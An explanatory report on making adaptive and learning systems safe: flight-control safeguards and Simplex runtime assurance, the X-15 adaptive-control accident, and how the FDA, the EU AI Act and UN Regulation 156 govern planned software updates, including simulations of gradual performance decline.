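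### Five safety objectives for an adaptive controller

Wilkinson and colleagues combine limits of this kind with other safeguards in five safety objectives, which they developed for an example flight controller.

| Safety objective | Main safeguard |
|---|---|
| Show during development that learning is stable and settles | A mathematical proof, with limits on the parameters and flight conditions |
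| Keep it stable and settling in flight | A monitor that checks convergence and starts a recovery if it fails |
| Let the adaptive controller act only when appropriate | Rules for engaging and disengaging it |
| Avoid dangerous jolts when it engages or disengages | A gradual hand-over |
| Prevent it from learning from noise | A dead band, which is a range of small signals that the learning rule ignores |

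During development, engineers have to write down every assumption behind the proof. One might be that the controller acts continuously, although real software acts in steps. They also set a maximum time for learning to settle and specify what the aircraft should do if learning takes longer.

In flight, software enforces the range limits while the monitor checks for broken assumptions, loss of stability or a shortage of computing power. The monitor is needed even with range limits because a gain can swing from one limit to the other without exceeding either.

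Engagement rules might allow adaptation only after a separate system has detected damage. This protects an undamaged aircraft from unnecessary learning, but the adaptive controller can't help if the detector misses the damage.

A gradual hand-over from a conventional controller to an adaptive one blends their commands. If the conventional controller commands 4 degrees of elevator, the adaptive one commands 10, and the blend shifts steadily over two seconds, the combined command after half a second would be 5.5 degrees. A slower hand-over is smoother but delays help in an emergency. Wilkinson and colleagues also suggest letting the adaptive controller learn before it takes over, so that it doesn't have to disturb the aircraft to get useful data.

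The dead band limits the drift that Rohrs and colleagues found. If sensor noise rarely exceeds 0.1 degrees per second, the controller might learn only from errors above 0.2, so that small noise cannot raise the gain. But the controller will leave real errors below 0.2 uncorrected, and a persistent disturbance above 0.2 can still cause drift.

Engineers have to design safeguards such as the dead band and the convergence monitor together. If the dead band stops learning during smooth flight, the monitor must not treat the pause as a failure.

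### Letting a simpler controller take over

Runtime assurance needs no proof about the learning controller. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which engineers originally devised to test new controllers and update them safely during operation. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it combines a high-performance controller, a simple safe controller and a monitor that switches between them. The safe controller typically stops the system or uses well-understood conventional control.

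Suppose a learning controller flies a drone with a top speed of 10 metres per second. The safe controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so the drone needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. The monitor checks the distance to the nearest wall ten times a second, and the drone can travel one metre between checks. If the monitor switches to braking whenever a wall is within 11 metres, the drone will never hit one.

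This argument works whatever the learning controller has learned, so engineers have to verify only the brakes, the distance sensor and a few lines of code. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the learning controller's authority instead of making the controller fully verifiable.

However, the guarantee depends on those simpler parts. If ice halves the drone's braking, it needs 20 metres to stop and could hit the wall at about 7 metres per second. The safe controller should also work differently from the learning one, because two copies of a design can fail in the same way. A monitor that is too strict will keep interrupting a learning controller that is working well.

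*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the same pattern to perception, the part of an autonomous system that recognises its surroundings, and lets the learned and verified parts cooperate more closely. An earlier design, Neural Simplex, used limited communication between its two controllers to reduce unnecessary switching. More cooperation could make the system more useful, but the verified part must not depend on the learned part being right.

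*GURU* (2026) uses the pattern in a hierarchy of AI agents for engineering and operations. Learned agents propose actions, validated calculation methods provide the verified alternative, and a rules engine selects between them.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most monitors check for immediate dangers, such as collisions or leaving the road. It adds checks on whether a command leaves the vehicle able to reach its remaining checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its budget. A safe detour, for instance, might leave a delivery vehicle without enough charge to finish its route.

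### When there is no safe fallback

Switching to a conventional controller won't help if damage has already made the aircraft impossible to fly with its old settings.

*A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems* (Rushby, 2009) distinguishes full-time from part-time adaptation. A controller that adapts all the time needs strong evidence of safety, such as a proof that it is safe for any values it could learn. Learning then affects only how well it performs, as with a gain limited to between 2 and 3.5. A controller that adapts only when the aircraft would otherwise crash might need less evidence, because even a risky controller could make a crash less likely. The main danger is that it starts when nothing is wrong.

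The designers of the Airbus A300 made this kind of mistake. They assumed that a reading of more than 40 degrees per second of roll must be an error, so the aircraft's systems reset the flight displays when they detected one. In 1997, American Airlines flight 903 really did roll that fast during a violent upset, and the pilots lost their instruments while they were trying to recover the aircraft.

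Rushby gives a formula for the risk of starting the adaptive mode wrongly. Let *f* be the proportion of flights that need the mode, *c* the cost of using it when it isn't needed, and *p* the probability that the monitor has a flaw that could trigger it wrongly. This part of the risk is at most

(1 − *f*) × *c* × *p*.

Suppose one flight in a million needs the adaptive mode, and *p* is one in 10,000. If every wrong activation destroyed the aircraft, the mode could save at most one aircraft in a million flights, but this limit would allow it to destroy about 100. To be sure of doing more good than harm, engineers would have to show that *p* is below about one in a million. In practice, many wrong activations would be harmless, but a rarely needed mode still requires an extremely reliable trigger.

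Deciding what to monitor is also hard. Checking that each component meets its own requirements may not be enough, because a system can fail while its parts appear to be working. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because certain fuel tanks were nearly empty. The aircraft had two fuel computers, and the healthier one was supposed to control the output. The system selected a computer that could not send output, and the backups did not take over because the computers had not reported that both had failed.

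Rushby would instead monitor the assumptions behind the safety argument. Before flight, engineers prove that the system is safe if certain assumptions hold, and during flight, monitors check whether they still do. Rushby has called this approach runtime certification, because some of the work that supports approval continues during operation. For the one-variable controller, the assumptions might be that *a* is between 0 and 1.5, that sensor noise stays within a known limit, and that the control surfaces follow commands.

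Software can help engineers find assumptions they have missed. In a small example based on the A340's computers, Rushby could not verify the safety argument with a proof tool until he had stated three assumptions. One was that two faulty computers would give different answers, since identical wrong answers would go unnoticed.

This seems the most promising way to certify a controller that learns in service, because it checks in flight the assumptions behind the proof made on the ground. But some assumptions are hard to check. For example, no sensor measures *a* directly. Rushby also warns that the safety argument may be wrong, in which case even a perfect monitor would check the wrong things.

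### What happened to the X-15

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew to the edge of space. One of the three aircraft had an adaptive control system called the MH-96. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the system raised its gains until the controls were on the verge of oscillating, then lowered them if the oscillation exceeded a set level. This let it adapt without measuring airspeed or air pressure.

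The system flew 65 times from December 1961, reaching an altitude of 354,200 feet (108 kilometres). For most of the flight, pilots rated it about the same as the fixed-gain systems on the other two aircraft, but they rated it better where the air was thin. It was especially useful during re-entry, when it damped oscillations earlier.

Pilots also found some of its behaviour strange. They were used to feeling the aircraft's balance change when the landing gear came down, but the system corrected this automatically. While slowing to land, they had to push the stick forward instead of pulling it back. Some made an adjustment beforehand to restore the familiar feel. NASA attributes most of the unusual handling to the stick commanding a rate of rotation, not to adaptation. Still, it shows that an aircraft can respond consistently yet feel unnatural to an experienced pilot.

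A more serious weakness was that the system set its gains by judging stability from small oscillations. Electrical noise and sharp pilot commands could produce similar signals and lower the gain at the wrong time. Looseness in the mechanical controls could also hide the oscillation, so the gain sometimes stayed too high as the aircraft descended into thicker air.

Even a small input could then make the system command the control surfaces to move faster than they could. Pitch and roll used the same surfaces, and on two flights the pilot briefly lost control of roll because pitch was using all the available movement.

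The MH-96 had upper and lower limits on its gains. But control surfaces have little effect in thin air and a strong effect in thick air, so a maximum gain that suits flight near space can be dangerous at lower altitudes. A better limit would change with air pressure, but the system would then need the measurements its designers wanted to avoid.

On 15 November 1967 the aircraft broke up, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, the motor of an onboard experiment began causing electrical disturbances that lasted nearly three minutes. The aircraft's heading drifted, and about four minutes after launch it went into a spin. It came out of the spin 29 seconds later in an inverted dive. Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 began driving the control surfaces back and forth at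 their maximum speed. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds later.

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft, and note that the MH-96 had a known tendency to oscillate near its maximum gain. But they say the more immediate cause was that neither the aircraft's systems nor ground control warned Adams that the controls and instruments might be unreliable. Ground controllers kept telling him that the flight looked good. Managers had also not required tests that might have revealed the experiment's electrical problem.

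Adams may have made a mode error as well. The main attitude display had two modes, and the evidence suggests that he responded to one as if it were the other. He also apparently forgot to switch off the MH-96 when he took manual control of the thrusters. Switching it off would probably have prevented the final oscillation.

The other analyses differ mainly in emphasis. NASA's 1971 account focuses on the overloaded control surfaces, which left the aircraft without effective control after the spin. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, stress the interactions between failing systems and oversights in the design of the pilot's displays and controls.

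Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, emphasize the controller more. They simulated the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated MH-96 could not adjust its gains well enough to recover. A modern controller that had a stability proof and allowed for the surfaces' limited movement recovered and completed the flight.

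The simulation by Dydek and colleagues can't support their conclusion that all of the X-15's roughly 200 flights would have been safe with modern controllers. It tested a kind of failure they had designed the new controller to handle, and it did not reproduce Adams's recovery from the spin. A better controller might well have prevented the last oscillation, but it would not have corrected a misread display or made ground control end the mission earlier.

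*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. That is somewhat reassuring, but few crewed vehicles have had such systems, so the record can't show that the systems are safe.

NASA continued to develop adaptive control. Jacklin describes a test of a neural-network controller on an F-15 fighter. The controller had a "confidence tool" that used the variation in the network's weights to estimate how well it was working, and did not require the correct weights. For a small fault in the left half of the tail, confidence was high while control errors were small. This is encouraging, but a useful monitor must also show low confidence when the network is failing, and results for one fault can't establish that.

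According to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, the agency also used ideas from the X-15 in an adaptive control system for its Space Launch System rocket. NASA did not abandon self-adjusting gains after the accident, but the accident is a strong reason to protect them from bad data and give the crew a reliable way to notice when they fail.

### Advice has no equation of motion

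All these safeguards rely on something engineers can measure, such as roll rate or the distance to a wall. Limits are harder to set for a system that gives advice. In *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, a study for NASA, Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015) examined a wide range of adaptive and intelligent algorithms and identified certification gaps for each approach. They expected future aircraft to include software that makes high-level decisions normally left to pilots, as well as software that moves the controls.

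If Collins Aerospace's altitude adviser learned from every flight instead of staying frozen, engineers would need three things to repeat the Lyapunov proof: an equation for how pilots respond to its recommendations, a prompt measure of error, and an ideal setting for the system to approach. But pilots follow advice for many reasons, the best altitude may be unclear even after landing, and pilots change their habits as they learn about the adviser.

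Developers can use rough equivalents of some of the safeguards by restricting recommendations to altitudes the aircraft can safely reach, waiting for enough evidence before changing the system, and keeping an earlier version as a fallback, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

These measures can prevent some harmful advice without ensuring that the rest is good. If the permitted range is 29,000 to 41,000 feet, recommendations of 31,000 and 37,000 feet both pass, even if one wastes a lot of fuel. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a similar limitation in a system that checks AI agents' proposed changes to cloud computing services. The system can strictly enforce the approval procedure, but its judgement of whether a change makes sense is only probabilistic.

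A proof about the software would also not cover what its user has come to expect. Developers could guard against disruptive updates by setting a minimum for Bansal and colleagues' compatibility score. For example, they could reject any update that gets wrong more than 1% of the cases the old version answered correctly in a fixed test set. This limit would be useful, but only for the cases tested.

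Finally, an adviser is easy to turn off, but doing so is safe only if the person can still do the job without it. A person who serves as the backup needs regular practice, unlike a backup controller, which engineers can verify once and expect to keep working.

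## How regulators approve changes in advance for medical devices, EU systems and vehicles

Aviation authorities review each new version of a trained model before it flies. For medical devices, US law also lets the regulator approve a limited set of future changes together with the first version. The manufacturer describes the changes, and how it will test them, in a predetermined change control plan. If the regulator accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes later without another application.

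A hypothetical alarm monitors hospital patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It detects 86% of patients with sepsis (a sensitivity of 0.86) and stays silent for 82% of the others (a specificity of 0.82). The manufacturer wants to retrain it every year. Under its plan, it may release a retrained version only if sensitivity is at least 0.85 and specificity at least 0.80 on patients whose data weren't used in training. The regulator has agreed to these minimums in advance, although it can't know what next year's parameters will be.

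The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed predetermined change control plans in 2019, and Congress wrote them into law in December 2022. FDA's current guidance for manufacturers, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), replaced a December 2024 version in August 2025. In the 2024 version, FDA explains that "should" in its guidance means a recommendation, not a requirement. But if a manufacturer departs from an authorised plan, FDA would generally consider the device unlawful to sell and could seek a seizure or an injunction.

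### The three parts of a US plan

According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), a plan under the current guidance needs a description of the modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. The 2024 version had the same three parts and described each in detail.

In the description, the manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make. FDA recommends listing a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Examples include retraining on new data, accepting images from another make of scanner, and improving results for a particular group of patients. The device must keep its intended use. For the sepsis alarm, "retrain the model once a year on new patients, using the same measurements" might be specific enough, but "improve the alarm with new data" would be too vague to test.

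The modification protocol is the manufacturer's procedure for making and checking each change. It covers four things:

- how the manufacturer will collect data and divide it between training and testing
- which parts of the model it may retrain, and what will prompt it to do so
- which tests a new version must pass
- how it will install the update, inform users and monitor the results

FDA wants developers to have no access to the test data. If they try 20 versions of the sepsis alarm on the same test patients and release the one with the best score, some of that score will be luck, and the alarm will probably do worse in hospitals. Manufacturers that plan to reuse test data therefore have to consider how to stop developers from learning too much about it.

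If a new version fails its tests, FDA recommends that the manufacturer record the failure and not release that version. The manufacturer may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes, separately and together. For example, one change might let the sepsis alarm use a new brand of heart monitor, while another retrains the model. Each might be safe alone, but the retrained model could rely heavily on a signal that the new monitor measures differently.

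FDA gives a hypothetical example of what a plan does and does not allow. A manufacturer may retrain an intensive-care alarm under its plan to reduce false alarms, provided that sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. One retrained version meets this condition, so the manufacturer can release it. Another turns out to predict that a patient will become unstable, which the original could not do. The manufacturer needs a new application to advertise this ability, because the plan did not include it or any method for testing it.

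Devices that produce text are harder to test because each answer has to be judged, and developers increasingly use another language model as the judge. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that FDA's guidance on these plans has no thresholds for validating such a judge. In a 2026 paper on generative AI devices, FDA suggested that manufacturers could rerun benchmarks on modified devices, but it did not specify what evidence they need when a language model has chosen the change. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes an independent clinical evaluation in these cases, which seems sensible because a model trained on an automated judge's scores may learn the judge's mistakes.

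### A candidate that catches more patients and still fails

After a year, the manufacturer of the sepsis alarm has a candidate with a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.78. In a group of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have sepsis, the two versions would perform as follows:

| | Current version | Candidate | Limit in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.86 | 0.88 | at least 0.85 |
| Specificity | 0.82 | 0.78 | at least 0.80 |
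| Septic patients detected | 86 | 88 | at least 85 |
| False alarms | 162 | 198 | at most 180 |

The manufacturer can't release the candidate under the plan. It would detect two more patients with sepsis but cause 36 more false alarms, or 18 for each extra patient detected. Some hospitals might accept that because untreated sepsis can kill, while others might worry that nurses would start to ignore the alarm. The manufacturer and the regulator decided which trade-offs were acceptable when they set the limits, before anyone had a particular product to defend.

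Fixed limits are easy to check, but they can block a change that most doctors would want. The manufacturer can still apply for approval of the candidate in the ordinary way. It might also reduce false alarms by making the candidate slightly less sensitive, if the plan allows this and the manufacturer has fresh data for another test.

The plan also has to account for chance. If the test includes 200 patients with sepsis and the candidate detects 176 of them, its measured sensitivity is 0.88. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.83 to 0.92, so the true sensitivity could be below the limit. A stricter plan would require the bottom of the interval to be at least 0.85. With a measured sensitivity of 0.88, that would take around 500 patients with sepsis, and a small hospital might need years to see that many.

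### Automatic changes and local versions

FDA's guidance also covers automatic changes, which nobody at the manufacturer has to approve individually. These include "continuous learning", FDA's term for learning in service. The manufacturer has to state in the plan whether a change will be automatic, manual or a mixture, and how often it expects to make it.

This is more permissive than the aviation approach, but it does not give general permission for automatic changes. FDA says it "will consider" plans that include them, depending on the device's risks and benefits, the specific change and FDA's experience with such plans. It suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on what automatic updates can do and discuss them with FDA early.

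For a sepsis alarm that updates itself every night, a limit on each parameter would be easy to enforce, but it might not keep sensitivity above 0.85. A nightly test would measure sensitivity directly, but it would need new patients with confirmed diagnoses. If a hospital had only two new cases of sepsis that day, the test would show very little. A monthly or yearly update is much easier to check.

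A plan can also allow different versions at different hospitals. The manufacturer has to explain which local conditions justify the differences, and FDA recommends that the labelling describe site-specific changes. Local versions could make the alarm more accurate, because hospitals differ in their patients and equipment. However, two versions within the same limits can behave quite differently.

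| In 1,000 patients, 100 with sepsis | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity | 0.93 and 0.80 | 0.85 and 0.90 |
| Missed patients | 7 | 15 |
| False alarms | 180 | 90 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 34% | 49% |

A nurse who moves from Hospital A to Hospital B could misjudge the alarm because the two versions have learned different thresholds. Both versions satisfy the plan, so the hospitals would need to tell staff about the difference.

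### How many devices have plans

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 (16.7%) of the 168 AI devices that FDA authorised in 2024. Fifteen were in radiology, four in neurology and three in anaesthesiology. FDA finalised its guidance on them only in December of that year, so the share may have risen since. Plans probably still cover a small part of the devices in use, because many are older. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* counts more than 1,247 authorised AI devices by mid-2025.

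These counts don't measure how much change the plans permit. A plan for yearly retraining and a plan for continuous learning would each count as one, so a device with a plan does not necessarily learn while in use.

The plan for Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, is cautious. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update that the manufacturer made without a new application. The new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. The developers also kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and checked that results for subgroups were not unacceptably worse than before. Retraining is planned and the model stays frozen between updates, so hospitals never use a version that the manufacturer hasn't tested.

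### How small permitted losses add up

A rule that allows a small loss at each update can allow a large loss over time. Suppose the sepsis plan set no minimum sensitivity and only required each version's sensitivity to be no more than 0.02 below the previous version's. Ten updates could lower sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.66. The alarm would then miss 34 of every 100 septic patients instead of 14, although every update had passed.

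Researchers call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials. Regulators may approve a new drug if trials show that it is not much worse than an existing one. If each new drug becomes the standard for the next, treatment can gradually get worse. The risk is greater with software because manufacturers can change it much faster and more cheaply than a drug.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated six policies for approving updates, running each simulation 50 times. They allowed an update to lose up to 0.05 in sensitivity or specificity if the other measure improved. The manufacturer had to demonstrate this with newly collected data.

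In one simulation, the manufacturer kept proposing slightly worse models. Each was 0.025 worse on one measure and 0.0125 better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated with each proposal. Each proposal looked like a reasonable trade-off on its own, but every two steps made the device worse on both measures. In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement.

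| Policy | What a new version has to pass | Final sensitivity, worsening proposals | Final sensitivity, mixed proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nothing, as there are no updates | 0.788 | 0.697 |
| Blind | Nothing, as every update is accepted | No better than guessing | 0.711 |
| Reset | A comparison with the last approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| Baseline | A comparison with the original version | 0.779 | 0.749 |
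| BAC | Comparisons with all approved versions, under a limit on bad approvals | 0.778 | 0.799 |
| BABR | The same comparisons, with a limit that loosens after proven improvements | 0.777 | 0.799 |

Under Reset, the device lost about 7 percentage points of both sensitivity and specificity when the proposals kept getting worse. Baseline prevented most of that loss but did badly with mixed proposals. Once the device had improved, a version much worse than the current one could still pass, because the original was easy to beat.

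The two most careful policies, BAC and BABR, avoided both problems. BAC, short for bad approval count, also accounts for the number of tests. A policy with a 5% chance of accepting each bad proposal has a better-than-even chance of accepting at least one of 15, assuming the tests are independent. BAC therefore has an error budget, which in these simulations was an average of 0.2 bad approvals over a window of 15 time steps. Each new test uses up some of the budget, and the policy recovers that amount when the test drops out of the window. BABR works similarly but gains extra budget when a new version proves clearly better than the last version that did so.

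Cautious approval policies delay good updates. In a third simulation, the manufacturer retrained a model as more data arrived. Final sensitivity was about 0.95 under BAC and 0.96 under Blind, but average sensitivity over the whole period was 0.825 and 0.922, so patients would have had a worse device for longer under BAC. They would have fared even worse with no updates, because the original model's sensitivity was only 0.574. A regulator that refused every change to prevent gradual decline could therefore do more harm than the decline would.

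The biggest limitation is that these policies mostly assume that patients and medical practice stay the same, yet changes in patients or equipment are a common reason to retrain. When simulated conditions changed so that different models were best at different times, BAC ended with a sensitivity of 0.633, compared with 0.773 for the model that never changed. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) studies policies for changing conditions. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

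FDA recommends comparing a new version with both the original and the last modified version. This combines Baseline and Reset, and would prevent the long decline in the first simulation if the margins were small. But a device could still lose improvements that it had made. Suppose the sepsis plan has the minimum of 0.85 and also limits each loss to 0.02:

| Version | Sensitivity | Passes the minimum and the comparison with the last version | No more than 0.02 below the best earlier version |
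|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.86 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.93 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.91 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 0.89 | yes | no |
| 5 | 0.87 | yes | no |
| 6 | 0.85 | yes | no |

Version 6 misses more than twice as many septic patients as version 2, yet it meets both conditions. Comparing each new version with the best earlier one would have stopped the decline at version 4. The manufacturer could add this comparison to its protocol with little extra work if it keeps the old versions and runs them on the new test data.

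US law also guards against passing the decline on to other products. Many manufacturers get a device onto the market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a plan, they must compare the new device with the version that FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. They can use a changed version for the comparison only after FDA has cleared it in a later application.

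### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has a similar exception for planned changes to high-risk AI systems. These include many safety components of products, as well as systems for sensitive uses such as recruitment. Before selling one, the provider needs a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Depending on the system, either an independent body or the provider carries out the assessment.

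Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after it goes on sale, Article 43(4) does not treat changes to the system and its performance as substantial modifications when the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation. Recital 128, in the Act's explanatory introduction, describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".

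The European exception explicitly covers systems that keep learning while in use. The sepsis alarm could retrain itself within limits that the provider had set and assessed beforehand. Starting to recommend antibiotics would change its intended purpose and require a new assessment.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how much detail providers must give about planned changes. Two assessors might reasonably disagree about whether "retrain on new patients while keeping sensitivity above 0.85" is enough. FDA's three-part plan is a useful model, but a European provider can't assume that a plan accepted in the United States will satisfy an EU assessor.

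A hospital could also take on the provider's legal duties if it retrained the alarm on its own patients in a way the manufacturer had not planned. As *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains, a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider under the Act. If the manufacturer's plan included local retraining, the retraining would not count as a substantial modification.

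Under Article 15(4), providers of systems that continue to learn must remove or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased output influences the data it later receives. They must also take suitable measures against any loops that remain.

A sepsis alarm could easily distort the data used to update it. If it sounds for a patient, a doctor gives antibiotics early, and the patient never develops clear sepsis, the hospital's records make the alarm look false. If the alarm learns from those records, it may stop warning about similar patients, who might then not get treatment. Feng and colleagues describe the same difficulty with a blood test for cancer. The result affects what doctors and patients do, so developers may be unable to measure how accurate it was.

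Requiring a minimum sensitivity would not necessarily catch this problem, because the test data could contain the same misleading records. The provider could ask specialists to review a sample of cases without seeing the alarm's output, or record which patients received treatment because of an alarm. These measures add work, but without something like them, the alarm could become less sensitive because its earlier warnings had led to successful treatment.

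### When the EU rules apply

The high-risk requirements were due to apply to most systems from August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law dated 8 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Type of high-risk system | New date for the main requirements |
|---|---|
| Sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
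| Products under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

These dates apply to the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the requirements those systems must meet, including Article 15(4). Article 43(4) is in a separate section that isn't listed in the postponement, but it can have little practical effect until the classification rules apply. A sepsis alarm that needs independent assessment as a medical device would fall under the later date.

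Systems on the market before the relevant date can stay there without meeting the new requirements unless their design changes significantly. The amending law's introduction does not specify whether retraining alone counts as a design change, so providers of older systems have a reason to avoid even useful updates until this is clearer.

Some products will follow their own rules. The amending law moves most requirements for AI in machinery into the EU's machinery legislation, and the new rules should apply by 2 August 2028. Civil aviation also has separate rules, and the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes them.

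Medical devices must satisfy the EU's Medical Device Regulation as well as the AI Act, and the two differ on what counts as an important change. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, the cost and paperwork of repeated assessment often lead manufacturers to sell devices with models that don't change. The proposed reform would add predetermined change control plans to the medical rules. These plans would help with yearly retraining, but not with improvements that nobody could describe when the manufacturer first applied.

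### Vehicle software updates

Cars also receive software updates after approval, but the international rules use a different method. *UN Regulation No 156*, from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE, 2021), came into force on 22 January 2021. According to the Gulf standards organisation GSO (2024), it covers several categories of road and farm vehicles that permit software updates.

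Under Regulation 156, the authority approves the manufacturer's system for managing updates. *UNECE R156*, a guide by the software company itemis, explains that a manufacturer must pass an audit of this system before it can get approval for a type of vehicle. The manufacturer must be able to show which software version runs on which type, and whether an update affects the vehicle's existing approval.

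A manufacturer that changes the colours on a car's music screen can record that the update affects no approved safety function and install it. If it changes how strongly the car steers itself back into its lane, it may need the authority's approval first. The manufacturer initially decides whether an update needs approval, so the audit of its procedures is important.

Under a US change control plan, the sepsis manufacturer gets permission for a particular future change, with limits on the results, whereas the car manufacturer shows that it has a reliable way to sort, record and install whatever updates it later develops. The vehicle approach is more flexible because nobody has to foresee each change, but the authority knows less in advance about how the vehicle will behave.

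Manufacturers use identification numbers to track the software that matters for approval. UL, a testing and certification company, gives the example of steering software. Its number starts with "RX79" because UN Regulation 79 covers steering, and the rest identifies the version. UL adds that the manufacturer must be able to restore the previous state if an update fails or is interrupted.

These numbers work well for frozen software, but if a car learned from its own driver, an inspector would also need a record of its learned state. Restoring the previous state after a failed installation wouldn't help with an update that installs correctly but makes the car behave badly. The manufacturer would have to notice the problem in cars on the road and withdraw the update.

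### Whether anyone has to test what users understand

An update that complies with any of the three sets of rules can still surprise people who are used to the old version. Under its plan, the sepsis manufacturer could release a version with a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.81. In every 100 septic patients, this version could miss up to 12 whom the old one would have detected. Bansal and colleagues' compatibility score would show this loss.

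FDA comes closest to addressing this. Its suggested questions for manufacturers include how a change might require them to consider clinical usability, and whether tests on stored data are enough or users need to interact with the device. For the sepsis alarm, a manufacturer might answer that no user test is necessary because the screen and buttons are the same. That answer would leave out what nurses have learned about when to trust the alarm.

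FDA puts more emphasis on telling users about changes. It recommends that labelling mention the plan and describe the changes already made, including current performance. The law also allows FDA to require labelling that users need as the device changes. Questions for manufacturers include whether users can read the new labelling before an update, whether they can decline the update, and whether there is a plan for returning to an earlier version. A busy nurse may still never read the labelling, and overall sensitivity and specificity wouldn't show that a device had become less accurate for one group of patients.

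A manufacturer could put a user test in its protocol. Nurses who knew the old alarm could read the update notice and then work through recorded cases with the new version. If the nurses missed more septic patients than before, the manufacturer would hold back the update. The test would take longer than running the software on stored data, so it would make most sense when an update changes which patients set off the alarm.

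Under the EU AI Act, providers must give users instructions that include the expected accuracy. They must also design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' abilities and limits. Articles 3(23), 15(4) and 43(4) do not specifically require providers to test with users how a planned change will affect that understanding, though an assessor could reasonably ask about it. The 2026 amendments also softened a general duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient knowledge of AI, but now they have to take measures to support that knowledge.

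Regulation 156 requires car manufacturers to be able to inform users about over-the-air updates, including changes to the vehicle's functions. It does not generally require them to check that drivers have understood. A driver might dismiss the message and discover only on the motorway that the car now brakes later than before.
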